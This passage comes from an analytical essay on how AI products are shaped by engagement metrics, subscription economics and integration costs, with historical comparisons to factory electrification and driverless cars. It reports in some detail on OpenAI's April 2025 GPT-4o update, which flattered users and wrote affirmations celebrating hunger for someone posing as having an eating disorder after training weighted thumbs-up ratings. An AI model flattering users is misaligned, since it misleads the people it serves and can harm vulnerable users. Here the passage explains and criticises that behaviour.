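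No user would notice a change of 0.15%. But Instagram had 2 billion daily users, so if each of them opened it only once a day, there would be 3 million more visits every day. Small gains also add up. It would take 64 improvements of 0.15% to raise a total by 10%, and Li reported that time spent on Instagram had grown by at least 10% in a year, largely because of better recommendations. (Sessions and time are different measures, so this is only a rough guide.)

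The more time people spend in an app, the more advertisements it can show them. In the same quarter, Meta showed 14% more advertisements than a year before and charged 12% more for each. Together, these increases would raise advertising revenue by about 28%, close to the actual rise of 27%. Li attributed the extra advertisements partly to people using the apps more and partly to changes in how many Meta shows for a given amount of use.

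A company's records show what people did, which may not be what they wanted. Li described time spent and reshares as strong signs that Instagram was matching videos to people well. That is often true, since people spend longer on videos they enjoy. But someone who meant to watch for ten minutes before bed and watched for fifty looks like a very satisfied user in the data.

In a hypothetical A/B test, people spend 20 minutes a day on version A and 23 on version B. When surveyed, 80% of version A's users say they are glad they spent the time, but only 65% of version B's do. A company that chooses by time spent will pick B, and unless it also runs the survey, it won't know it has made a trade-off.

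Meta does let Instagram users write instructions for their recommendations in ordinary language, and Facebook has a similar feature. Li reported that more than 80% of the people who engaged with it were retained. This is encouraging, but those people had gone looking for the controls, and the figure doesn't measure whether they got the feed they asked for.

### The update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

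The clearest public example of this kind of selection in a chatbot came in April 2025 and involved no advertisements. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and the new version was noticeably *sycophantic*, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It praised poor ideas and encouraged users' anger, doubts and impulsive plans.

In one of several examples in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a person posing as someone with an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and it wrote them.

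According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on several *reward signals*, which are scores for things such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. For this update, it added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early view was that each change had looked good individually, but that together they had weakened the main signal limiting flattery.

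To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose training combines a main score with a score from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. An honest answer gets 0.8 on the main score and 0.5 from users, and a flattering answer gets 0.6 and 0.9.

| Weight on users' thumbs | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 30% | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

If one change moves the weight from 20% to 30%, the honest answer still wins. A second change of the same size would also look harmless if OpenAI tested it separately, but the two together make the flattering answer win.

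OpenAI's tests before the launch didn't catch the problem. The model did well on standard sets of questions, and the small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the tests required before launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the good test results and launched it, which it later called the wrong decision.

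OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. On Sunday night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It promised to test for sycophancy before future launches, to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good, and to give more weight to testers' impressions. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain models early.

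OpenAI used the thumbs buttons as a quick and plentiful signal in place of what it cared about. This resembles what happens when a company tries to keep people online, except that the buttons measure approval, not time. In its first explanation, which the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Someone rating a single answer can't tell whether a compliment that pleases them now will be worthless to them by the twentieth time.

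The episode is also some evidence that selection has limits. The flattering model did better in the A/B test but lasted only a few days in public. However, users could see this fault, and they would probably be slower to notice a model that was only slightly too agreeable.

OpenAI also admitted to a forecasting mistake. People were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more often than they had even a year earlier. OpenAI had not made this use a main focus of its safety work, although flattery does far more harm in personal advice than in help with tidying up an email.

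### Companion chatbots

Some companies sell chatbots specifically for friendship, romance or emotional support. The best known of these *companion chatbots* include Replika and Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters. Estimates of how common this use is depend heavily on what one counts.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that Character.AI was handling 20,000 queries a second, a fifth as many as Google Search. Character.AI's share would be much smaller if measured by number of users, because a conversation with a character can run to hundreds of messages, while a person looking for a plumber may search only once or twice. The paper also cites a figure that people spend about four times as long with companion chatbots as with ChatGPT. Yet only about 2% of ChatGPT messages concerned relationships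 and personal reflection, as mentioned earlier, and 71.5% of the participants in the paper's own study had never used a companion chatbot. Most likely, a minority of people use these products a great deal, which would make the products very attractive to a company that judged them by time spent.

In a randomised trial, Fang and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people, averaging about 40 years old, to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Each person got one of three versions (text, a neutral voice, or an engaging voice that was more expressive and emotionally responsive) and one of three tasks (talking about anything, a personal subject, or an impersonal one). *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), which covers the wider project, reports that participants received $100 and that the researchers registered their questions in advance.

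The table gives the main results for the engaging voice and for time spent, after adjusting for how people scored at the start.

| Outcome | Scale | Engaging voice compared with text, for equal time | More time per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1 to 4 | −0.03 | +0.03 |
| Socialising with people | 0 to 5 | +0.03 (may be chance) | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence on the chatbot | 1 to 5 | −0.11 | +0.10 |
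| Problematic use | 1 to 5 | −0.04 | +0.04 |

People who had the engaging voice did slightly better than people who had text, and people who spent more time with ChatGPT did worse on every measure. Only the first comparison is a proper experiment, because the researchers assigned each person a version but let them choose how long to use it. Someone who falls out with a friend during the study may become lonelier and also use ChatGPT more, without either causing the other.

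The comparison for equal time also leaves out how long people used each version, which matters to a company. They used the engaging voice for 6.16 minutes a day, the neutral voice for 5.56 and text for 4.35. Fang and colleagues plot time in minutes, so the last column probably gives points per extra minute. If it does, and if time itself causes dependence, then using the engaging voice for 1.81 minutes longer than text would add about 0.18 points of dependence, more than the 0.11 points that the voice took away. We don't know whether either condition holds, but a company choosing among the three versions by time spent would pick the engaging voice either way.

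The results for conversation topics were mixed, which complicates the claim that companions are bad for people. Participants who discussed personal subjects ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent on the chatbot than those who talked about anything they liked. Among heavy users, impersonal conversations were associated with greater dependence.

This trial can't settle how harmful companion chatbots are. Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly overall, but every group used a chatbot, so the season could have caused both declines. The participants used ordinary ChatGPT, with some changes to its voice and manner, and even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day. The trial therefore didn't measure use like that of a teenager who spends three hours every evening with a favourite character.

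There is a reasonable case that companion chatbots help people. Fang and colleagues cite research suggesting that loneliness affects about a third of people in industrialised countries and that chronic loneliness is linked to a nearly 30% higher risk of death. Other studies they cite found that even short-term chatbot use could reduce loneliness and may have helped prevent some suicides. Heavy use isn't always a bad sign. In one study of online games, the most involved players were doing better than lonely people who played casually.

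Some Replika users, however, came to believe that the chatbot had needs and feelings they had to look after, which could harm their mental health. Others withdrew from their human relationships. The effect probably depends largely on what the chatbot replaces. Talking to one is more likely to help someone who would otherwise have spent the evening alone than someone who would have phoned a sister. Records of time spent can't distinguish between these two people, so a company that selects products by time spent won't necessarily end up with the one that helps.

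### Two feeds of generated video

In autumn 2025, two large companies tried endless feeds of AI-generated videos within days of each other. If competition for attention were the main force deciding which AI products spread, these feeds should have been a huge success.

Meta's *Introducing Vibes* (2025) announced a feed of short AI-generated videos at the centre of the Meta AI app, where people could also make videos or alter other people's. OpenAI put its feed in a separate app named Sora after its video model.

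Sora started better, with a million downloads in less than a week, according to eWeek's *From 1M Downloads to Shutdown*, and it reached the top of the US App Store. But Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026) reports that new downloads fell by 32% in December, when most apps do well. International Business Times UK puts downloads at more than three million in November 2025 and about 1.1 million in February 2026. An app's store ranking mainly reflects how many people are curious enough to download it, not how many come back.

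Ubergizmo (2026) reports that the Sora app earned only $2.1 million in total from in-app purchases. Estimates of its running costs differ widely. *Why Sora failed*, by the investment research firm Sacra, puts them at $15 million a day, or about $1.30 for each ten-second clip. PixelMind AI's *OpenAI Pulls the Plug on Sora* (2026), a much weaker source, repeats a reported figure of roughly $1 million a day.

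Sacra also estimates that the app had about five million monthly users. At $1.30 a clip, $15 million a day would pay for about 11.5 million clips, or more than two a day for every monthly user. That seems too high, unless the figure describes the busiest period or includes people using the model in other ways. A cost of $1 million a day would mean about one clip a week for each user, which is easier to believe. Even at that lower cost, the app's total revenue from purchases would have covered only about two days of operation.

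Advertising might not have saved it. Suppose advertisers paid half a cent per viewing (an invented figure). A clip that cost $1.30 to make would then need 260 viewings to pay for itself. A popular clip would easily get that many, but one made to amuse three friends would earn back almost none of its cost. On TikTok or Instagram, by contrast, the people who film the videos bear most of the cost of making them.

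OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close Sora, with the app ending on April 26 and developers' access to the model on September 24 (*OpenAI Exits Video Generation*). Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) explains that all the leading AI companies were short of computing power, and that OpenAI wanted to concentrate on products for businesses as competition from Anthropic and Google increased. So even if Sora had covered its costs, it would also have had to earn more from each chip than a coding tool could, which was unlikely. Celebrity deepfakes had also brought the company complaints and legal risk.

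Vibes didn't fail in the same way, but it is hard to tell how well it did. Newsio (2025) reports that the Meta AI app had 3.9 million downloads by October 18, up 56% on the previous month. *Meta AI app surges past 2.7 million daily users* (Çelebi, 2025) cites a different research firm's estimate that daily installations had risen from under 200,000 to 300,000. Those 2.7 million daily users would be less than 0.1% of the 3.6 billion people who used at least one of Meta's apps daily by mid-2026.

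At the end of October 2025, Meta's managers told investors that people were coming back to Vibes and that use was growing every week, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Flags Bigger 2026 AI Buildout as ‘Superintelligence’ Drive Accelerates*. Meta's *Bringing Vibes to Europe* (2025) followed in November, and Social Media Today later reported a test of a separate Vibes app in Brazil and Mexico. Nobody mentioned Vibes on the July 2026 call. Meta still had instructions for the app on its website in August, so it hadn't closed the app. But Meta was earning more than $59 billion a quarter from advertising and could afford to keep a disappointing product running for a long time.

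On that July call, Zuckerberg was enthusiastic about adding generated content to Meta's existing platforms, where he said its new image and video models would add a "nearly infinite universe of personalized content" to what people already saw from friends and creators. This may well be a more successful form than a separate app. Sacra notes that people mostly watched AI videos on Instagram and TikTok even while Sora was open, and Vibes let people post their videos to Instagram and Facebook from the start. People seem to have been fairly happy to watch generated videos, but much less interested in going to an app that had nothing else.

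Zuckerberg's plan still has a cost problem, because a truly personal video has only one viewer and its cost can't be spread across thousands. At Sora's estimated cost per clip, no plausible advertisement could pay for a video made for one person. Video models would have to become hundreds of times cheaper, or Meta would have to personalise mainly by choosing among videos that other people had already made.

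### Customers who get their answer and leave

Most chatbot use is practical, and someone who wants to fix a dripping tap doesn't want a long conversation about it. A company that charges a flat subscription doesn't want one either, because its ideal customer might be someone who gets a good answer in a minute, leaves, and renews each month.

A company that makes its money from subscriptions should want people to come back often, but has no reason to make each visit longer. Suppose a chatbot subscription costs $20 a month and each hour of use costs the company 50 cents. A person who uses the chatbot for 10 hours a month brings in $15 of profit, and one who uses it for 20 hours brings in $10. But people who use a product more may also be less likely to cancel. If 10% of the light users cancel each month, they stay for 10 months on average and bring in $150 in total. If only 5% of the heavy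 users cancel each month, they stay for 20 months and bring in $200. The best customer would use the chatbot for 10 hours a month and stay for 20 months, which would bring in $300.

Meta's products show how what a company tries to maximise depends on who pays. Meta celebrates when people stay longer on Instagram, but it also sells *business agents*, which answer a company's customers on WhatsApp. Li described how Movida, a Brazilian car rental company, used one to handle bookings, and returning customers could reserve a car in as few as three messages. Meta boasted about this speed because it was selling completed bookings rather than time. Movida reported 44% more daily bookings through WhatsApp than in the same period a year before.

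The objection therefore seems right about a large part of the market, which makes it less likely that every chatbot will try to keep people talking. It applies less well to companion chatbots, where people come for the conversation, or to the free version of ChatGPT now that it carries advertisements. The GPT-4o episode also counts against it. A subscription removes the reason to waste customers' time, but the company still needs customers to like its product. OpenAI had no advertisements in 2025, but it still released a model that flattered people, because users in a test had liked it.

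Time spent may also become a less useful measure as people hand more work to agents. Zuckerberg expects billions of people to have a personal agent that works for them day and night, though Meta hadn't released one by July 2026. Users would be asleep for much of the time it worked, so Meta would have to judge it by another measure, such as whether they gave it another task the next day.

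## How the cost of fitting a technology into existing work decides where it appears

An *integration cost* is what an adopter must spend, beyond the price, to make a technology work, including spending on new procedures, data, checking, training and legal cover. For example, an agent that works overnight needs access to its user's files and accounts, and somebody has to check what it did. Integration costs for the same technology can differ greatly between workplaces, so they strongly influence where it appears first and in what form.

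### Electric motors in American factories

A nineteenth-century American factory usually ran all its machines from one water wheel or steam engine. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how the engine turned long metal shafts under the ceiling of every floor, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a broken shaft could stop a whole room.

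Manufacturers began driving machinery with electric motors in about 1883. At first they usually replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts, belts and pulleys, so the factory's layout stayed the same. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms this way. Some older plants still used this arrangement until the 1960s.

In the 1890s some manufacturers divided their machines into groups and gave each group a short shaft and its own motor. Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* reports that 43 motors turned 5,260 feet of shafting at General Electric's plant in Schenectady, or about 120 feet each. Later, manufacturers put a separate motor on every machine, so the machines could stand in whatever order suited the work. David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999)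 describes how factories could then be single-storey, with lighter walls, since these no longer had to support heavy shafts. A manager could also rearrange one department without shutting down the others.

All this took decades. The table shows how much of the power capacity for driving factory machines was electric, using Devine's figures.

| Year | Electric motors' share of capacity |
|---|---|
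| 1899 | 5% |
| 1909 | 25% |
| 1919 | 53% |
| 1929 | 78% |

Rosenberg gives similar numbers, 25% in 1910 and 75% in 1930, but describes them as the share of *factories* that used electric power, when they are almost certainly shares of horsepower. The two shares can differ widely because one huge steel mill can have as much horsepower as hundreds of workshops.

David and Wright think factories were slow to adopt electric power before the 1920s largely because it didn't pay to replace old plants that still worked. Suppose, using invented figures, that a steam-powered factory costs $100 a day to run, an electric one costs $80, and building either costs the equivalent of $30 a day. Someone starting a new business would compare $130 with $110 and choose electricity. Someone who already owned a steam-powered factory would compare $100 with $110 and keep it, because they had already paid to build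 it.

This helps explain who adopted electricity first. Rosenberg quotes the economic historian Paul David, who found that the early adopters were mainly industries building plants for the first time, such as tobacco, fabricated metals, transport equipment and electrical machinery. The older industries mostly waited for their buildings to wear out.

Printers were also early users, and by 1889 printing and publishing had more than a quarter of all the electric motor capacity in manufacturing. They valued clean power and steady speeds, and many needed only a little power. A small steam engine burned 7 to 10 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, while a large one could run on 1.5. In 1891 the engineer Louis Bell reported that a common charge for running an electric motor was $6 a month per horsepower. At that price, five horsepower cost about as much as the wages of the man who would otherwise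 have tended the steam engine. A small printer could buy power from a central generating station that served many customers, instead of building and staffing its own power plant.

For about three decades, output across manufacturing grew less than 1% a year faster than the labour and capital used to produce it. Between 1919 and 1929 the gap widened to more than 5% a year. David and Wright attribute only part of this to electricity. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and hourly industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. This pushed companies to reorganise work, and good conditions for investment let them build new plants for the reorganised work.

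Factories first bought electric motors to replace steam engines, as a forecaster in 1885 might have expected. But the largest gains came from a different form, with a small motor on every machine, which required a different factory design.

### The inventing that computer users had to do

Office computers needed a similar reorganisation. Bresnahan and Greenstein (1996), in *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers*, use *co-invention* to mean the experimenting and inventing that users must do before a new technology is worth much to them. A bank that buys a computer, for example, still has to work out how to use it to run a network of cash machines.

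One example is the switch from mainframes to client/server systems. A mainframe is a large central computer that does all the work. In a client/server system, personal computers handle the display and simple tasks, and get data from smaller central machines. In the late 1980s, technologists expected large organisations to switch fairly quickly, because the new systems were supposed to combine the power of a mainframe with the convenience of a personal computer.

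Bresnahan and Greenstein followed 12,545 American establishments that had used a mainframe in 1989, close to 60% of the country's large-system users, until 1994. The evidence supported their suspicion that the establishments with the most complicated systems would switch last, because they had the most to redesign. Complex or unusual uses made switching expensive, and software from outside suppliers couldn't easily bring the cost down. This contradicted a popular theory that these establishments would switch first because they were the most frustrated with their existing systems.

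They also rejected the ideas that suppliers had locked customers in and that computer departments had obstructed change. Their case against obstruction seems weaker. One of their main measures was the share of an establishment's important software that it had written itself. A high share could mean that the establishment had unusual needs or that it had a powerful computer department with a lot to lose from change.

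Hardware historically made up only a fifth to a quarter of a typical central computing facility's budget, so halving the price of hardware would save the facility only 10% to 12.5% of its budget. A forecast of adoption based on the falling price of computers would therefore leave out most of the cost.

At first, companies added servers without removing their mainframes. Total mainframe capacity in corporate data centres kept growing, but more slowly. The study's sample leaves out new organisations that never had a mainframe and went straight to the newer systems. If they behaved like the tobacco and electrical companies of the early 1900s, they probably moved fastest, and the study would make the transition look slower than it was.

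### When adoption pays

A simple rule captures much of this. Adopting a technology pays when

*tasks per year × saving per task × years of use > one-off cost*

Suppose a firm has 10,000 insurance claims to process each year, and an AI system would save $4 on each. Connecting the system to the firm's records, testing it and training the staff would cost $200,000. The firm would save $40,000 a year, so it would need five years to recover the cost. Now suppose a supplier builds one system and processes claims for 50 such firms.

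| Arrangement | One-off cost | Saving per year | Time to repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm builds its own system | $200,000 | $40,000 | 5 years |
| A supplier builds one system for 50 firms | $200,000 | $2 million | About 5 weeks |
| The supplier also spends $20,000 connecting each firm | $1.2 million | $2 million | About 7 months |
| The supplier has to start again for each firm | $10 million | $2 million | 5 years |

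The supplier's times assume that it keeps the whole saving. If it passed half on to its customers, it would need twice as long, or about ten weeks, which would still be very attractive. A forecaster should therefore often expect a shared service to appear before in-house systems, even when every firm would eventually like its own. The last row is the exception, because pooling helps only as far as the customers are alike, and Bresnahan and Greenstein found that large computer users often weren't.

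The saving in the rule is what remains after the cost of checking. If an employee has to check every claim, at $3 each, the firm saves only $1 a claim and needs 20 years to recover its money. A more accurate model would help only if the firm trusted it enough to check fewer claims.

AI systems also go out of date quickly. A firm that expected to replace its system after two years could justify spending at most $80,000 on it. The firm might also do better to wait if the one-off cost would fall from $200,000 to $100,000 within a year, since waiting would save $100,000 and lose only $40,000 of benefits. Rapid progress can therefore delay in-house adoption by giving managers a good reason to wait for better and cheaper systems.

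### Coding agents

Programming is one of the easiest kinds of work to fit an AI agent into. Programs are already text on a computer, so nobody has to digitise anything. A programmer can run tests, which often show within minutes whether new code works, and can undo a bad change. Many programmers can also install an agent themselves, without a company-wide project. If setting one up takes a day that costs the employer $500, and the agent then saves $4 on each of ten small tasks a day, it would pay for itself in 12.5 working days.

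A language model might be just as good at summarising a patient's history as at writing code, but a hospital would have a harder time using it than a software company would. The history may be spread over several computer systems, a mistake may not show up for weeks, and a doctor usually can't connect a new program to patients' records without permission. Coding agents could therefore become common years before medical ones, even if the models were equally good at both.

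Coding agents have spread quickly. Willison (2026) wrote in a blog post, *Research acceleration*, that OpenAI's account of its own researchers showed programming with agents taking off there in 2026, as it had for almost everyone else. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that the company's agents were doing more than three days' work for every day a human researcher worked.

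By November 2026, when OpenAI published *Research acceleration*, its median researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or $600,000 a year over 250 working days. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the heaviest users used up to $23,000 a day. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, so these figures don't show what an ordinary company would be willing to spend.

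Outside customers are also paying a lot. Anthropic said that its coding agent, Claude Code, reached $1 billion in annualised revenue in November 2025, six months after general release, and had passed $2.5 billion by February 2026. Most of the growth in 2026 came after that, so current revenue is probably much higher.

Low integration costs can't explain why agents became useful only recently, though, because programs were just as digital and as easy to test in 2015. The models also had to improve. Willison (2026) wrote that two models released in November 2025 were only slightly better than earlier ones but had crossed an "invisible capability line", which suddenly made many much harder coding problems solvable. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from less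 than ten minutes a year earlier. It seems that better models largely decided when agents became useful, while low integration costs did much to make programmers among the first to use them.

Some programming is still hard to hand over to AI agents. A bank may have a forty-year-old payments system with few tests, written by people who have retired. An agent that can write a new app in an afternoon might need weeks of human help before the bank would run its changes.

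### Driverless cars

In August 2013 Nissan announced that it would be ready to sell several self-driving models by 2020. In October 2016 Elon Musk said that all new Teslas had the hardware to drive themselves, and he planned by the end of 2017 to have one cross the United States without anyone touching the controls. Both companies were thinking mainly of cars that ordinary people would buy.

The first driverless cars that members of the public could regularly ride in were taxis. Waymo, which began as a project at Google, opened a fully driverless service to the public around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2020. Private buyers mostly got driver assistance, in which the car can steer and brake but the driver must watch the road and remains responsible. Google had considered selling a similar system but dropped the idea after employees testing it stopped paying attention.

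In *The Third Transportation Revolution* (2016), John Zimmer, a co-founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that self-driving fleets would provide most Lyft rides within five years. He was right about the form, fleets, but badly wrong about the date. AT&T made the opposite mistake with the Picturephone.

The adoption rule would have favoured Zimmer's choice. Suppose the sensors and computers add $50,000 to the price of a car. A private owner who drives 300 hours a year, and would pay $10 to avoid each hour of driving, gains $3,000 a year and needs almost 17 years to recover the cost. A taxi that works 12 hours a day for 350 days a year replaces 4,200 hours of a driver's time. At $20 an hour, that is worth $84,000 a year, so the equipment pays for itself in about seven months. These figures are invented, and a real fleet also has to pay for cleaning, charging and support, but the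 taxi's advantage is so large that only very different costs would reverse it.

Fleets also make several integration costs easier to bear:

- **Mapping.** Waymo makes a detailed map of an area before it carries passengers there. A fleet can spread the cost over thousands of rides on the same streets. A private owner expects a car to work on a road trip as well as at home.
- **Remote help.** A Waymo car that meets something confusing, such as a blocked lane, can ask a person in an operations centre for advice. If one person can look after 20 cars (an invented figure), each car needs only a twentieth of a salary. That is still a lot to add to the cost of a family car that spends most of the day parked.
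- **Liability.** After a crash, a private owner, the manufacturer and an insurer might argue over who had ignored a warning or let a sensor get dirty. A company that runs its own fleet controls the maintenance and the software, so it is much clearer who should answer for a fault. It can also take every car off a dangerous road on the same day.

By November 2026, Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week. Waymo analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

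Fortune also reports that on November 11 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. It then paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept operating on city streets. By the end of the month it had issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

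Regulators consider what kinds of mistakes driverless cars make, as well as how often they crash. A car that tries to go around a police roadblock worries them even if nobody gets hurt. And because Waymo's cars share the same software, a mistake made by one is likely to be made by the others. A forecaster who looked only at the crash figures would therefore have wrongly expected driverless cars to be welcome on every kind of road by then.

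### Whether better AI removes these costs

People who study AI disagree about how long integration costs will matter. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will probably transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products. In their view, a better model speeds up only part of this process, because adoption can go only as fast as people, organisations and institutions change. They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous.

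They also warn against measuring adoption by counting users. In a 2024 survey they discuss, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, accepted that companies would have to do a lot of tedious work to use the AI systems of the time. But he predicted that AI would become a "drop-in remote worker", which could join a company much as a new remote employee does, using the same software, messages and documents. If he was right, many companies would still be struggling to integrate the weaker systems when the new ones arrived and made most of that effort unnecessary. The economic effects could then come quite suddenly.

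The disagreement is partly about what integration costs consist of. An AI system that can use ordinary programs and make sense of untidy files should greatly reduce these costs if they come mainly from building special software and tidying up data. But a more capable system may not help much if the main difficulty is getting permission, assigning responsibility and persuading people to work differently.

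Checking lies somewhere in between. *AI Exposure and AI Resilience* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026), which proposes a method for assessing software companies, points out that uncertainty can build up over a long series of steps, so a company needs ways to detect errors and keep responsibilities clear. Suppose a task has 20 steps, and a single mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time completes the task about 67% of the time. At 99.8% per step, it succeeds about 96% of the time. A small improvement in the model could therefore remove most of the need for corrections, although somebody still has to be responsible for the 4% of tasks that fail.

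#### What the 2026 evidence shows

OpenAI should be one of the easiest places to use AI workers. Its researchers do digital work, they understand the models, and they don't need a regulator's permission to let an agent run an experiment. Of the research tasks OpenAI's agents received that would have taken a person two to four hours, they completed an estimated 46% without help in October 2026, up from 23% in March.

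Doubling in seven months is much faster than any change in American factories, which supports Aschenbrenner's view. However, the figures cover only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over to the agents. They would exaggerate the agents' improvement if researchers had learned to pick tasks that suited the agents, and understate it if researchers had started handing over harder ones.

The agents' success also varied widely with the type of work. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. A manager would have to spend time finding out which tasks the agents do well before relying on them, and the answer changes with each new model.

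Longer tasks needed more supervision. The Rundown AI, a newsletter citing OpenAI's September data, reports that people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but researchers also had more computing power by then, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from the agents.

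As agents take over some tasks, the remaining ones take up a larger share of people's time. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* raises the possibility that hard-to-automate tasks will come to limit progress. If agents instantly did half of a researcher's work and the other half took as long as before, the researcher could get at most twice as much done, even if the agents became better at their half.

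So even inside OpenAI, the agents of late 2026 were not drop-in workers, and Narayanan and Kapoor were right to expect people to stay heavily involved. But adoption in this kind of work looks faster than their comparison with electricity suggests, because an OpenAI researcher can switch to a better agent on the day it comes out, while a factory owner in 1900 had to wait for a building to wear out.

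Most companies are less well prepared than OpenAI. Costa (2026), in *The Deployment Wall*, argues that model quality is no longer their main obstacle. He cites a 2025 study from MIT's Project NANDA, in which about 95% of companies' generative AI pilots had no measurable effect on profit, even though spending on the technology had tripled in a year to about $37 billion. He says a project has to pass six stages: choosing a model, connecting it to the company's systems, setting up oversight, redesigning the work, getting people to use it, and producing a measurable benefit.

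If only 5% of projects get through all six stages, about 61% must pass each one on average. This makes the 95% figure easier to understand, but it doesn't show that Costa has found the right stages, because almost any list of obstacles could produce the same result. He says his rates for the stages are only illustrative. He also works for HCLTech, a company that helps businesses install technology, so he has a professional interest in the conclusion.

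The 95% figure is also easy to misread. A pilot that worked perfectly and saved $40,000 a year would not show up in the accounts of a company with a billion dollars in revenue. And the projects dated from 2025 or earlier, before the models that Willison thought had passed an important threshold, so they are weak evidence about what companies could do with the agents of late 2026.

Costa acknowledges that model quality may matter more for very small organisations, which have simple data and few rules to follow. This fits the history of electricity, in which small printing firms and new industries could adopt motors without rebuilding anything.

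Waymo's trouble on the freeways supports both sides. Better AI would have avoided the mistake by recognising that the road was closed. But California decided the consequences, and Waymo can't change the state's rules by updating its software. Road agencies could also help by publishing closures in a form that cars can read. This would be a complement to self-driving cars, as optical fibre was to the laser, and it might solve the problem sooner than a better model would.

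The idea of an AI system that fits in like a new employee also leaves out what employers already have in place for people: contracts, managers, insurance and a long history of court cases about who is responsible for an employee's mistakes. Very little of this applies neatly to an agent. A company might therefore find it easier to buy finished work from a supplier that uses agents and accepts responsibility for the results than to take on the agents itself. For the supplier, this would be the pooled arrangement from the insurance example, with legal cover included in the price.

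Better AI therefore seems likely to lower integration costs quickly for work that is digital, easy to check and lightly regulated, and much more slowly for work that needs permission from someone outside the company. The average adoption rate across the economy would hide this difference. A better test would be to give the same agents to established and new companies in the same industry and country. If the new companies got far more out of them, as the builders of new factories did with electric motors, old systems and habits would be the main obstacle. If both did equally badly, the agents probably wouldn't be good enough yet.

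## How well AI forecasters foresaw the products that appeared

Years before companies sold general-purpose AI, several writers described what it might be like. Most were asking which designs would be safe, but their designs were also rough forecasts of products.

### Oracles, tools and services

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described three main types of AI that would far exceed human abilities. An *oracle* answers questions. A *genie* carries out a command and then waits for another. A *sovereign* pursues a broad, long-term goal without waiting for instructions. He thought an oracle would be the easiest to confine, because it could be useful even if it could act on the world only by giving answers.

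Companies in 2026 sell rough equivalents of oracles and genies, though weaker than the ones Bostrom had in mind. Someone who asks ChatGPT about a rash is using an oracle, and a programmer who tells a coding agent to fix a bug is using a genie. Bostrom treated the choice between the two as a major design decision, but the same model can do both jobs. A company can turn a chatbot into an agent by giving the model tools and letting it run longer. The oracles aren't confined either, since chatbots routinely search the web.

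Other people hoped that AI would remain a tool. In 2012 Karnofsky suggested that it could work like Google Maps, which proposes a route and leaves the driving to the user. The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents would beat tools economically, partly because they don't have to wait for people and partly because they can choose what to learn from.

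Some invented numbers illustrate the first reason. If an AI system takes one second to propose each step of a task and a person takes 59 seconds to approve it, doubling the system's speed saves half a second per step, while removing the approval step saves 59 seconds. As AI gets faster, the person accounts for a larger share of the delay.

Gwern was right that AI would move from tools toward agents, and coding agents are the best evidence. But his argument doesn't help predict which work agents would take on first, and that depended heavily on the cost of integrating them. Tools also haven't disappeared, since ordinary chatbots are still very popular.

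In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argued that advanced AI would probably take the form of many services, each doing a limited task such as translation or design. Some services would develop new ones, so the whole collection could become extremely capable without containing a general agent.

| Writer | Expected form | Closest form in 2026 | Main difference |
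|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Oracles, genies or sovereigns | Chatbots and agents | One model serves as both oracle and genie |
| Gwern | Agents that replace tools | Coding agents | Chatbots remain hugely popular |
| Drexler | Many specialised services | Models sold through programming interfaces | The same general model provides many of the services |

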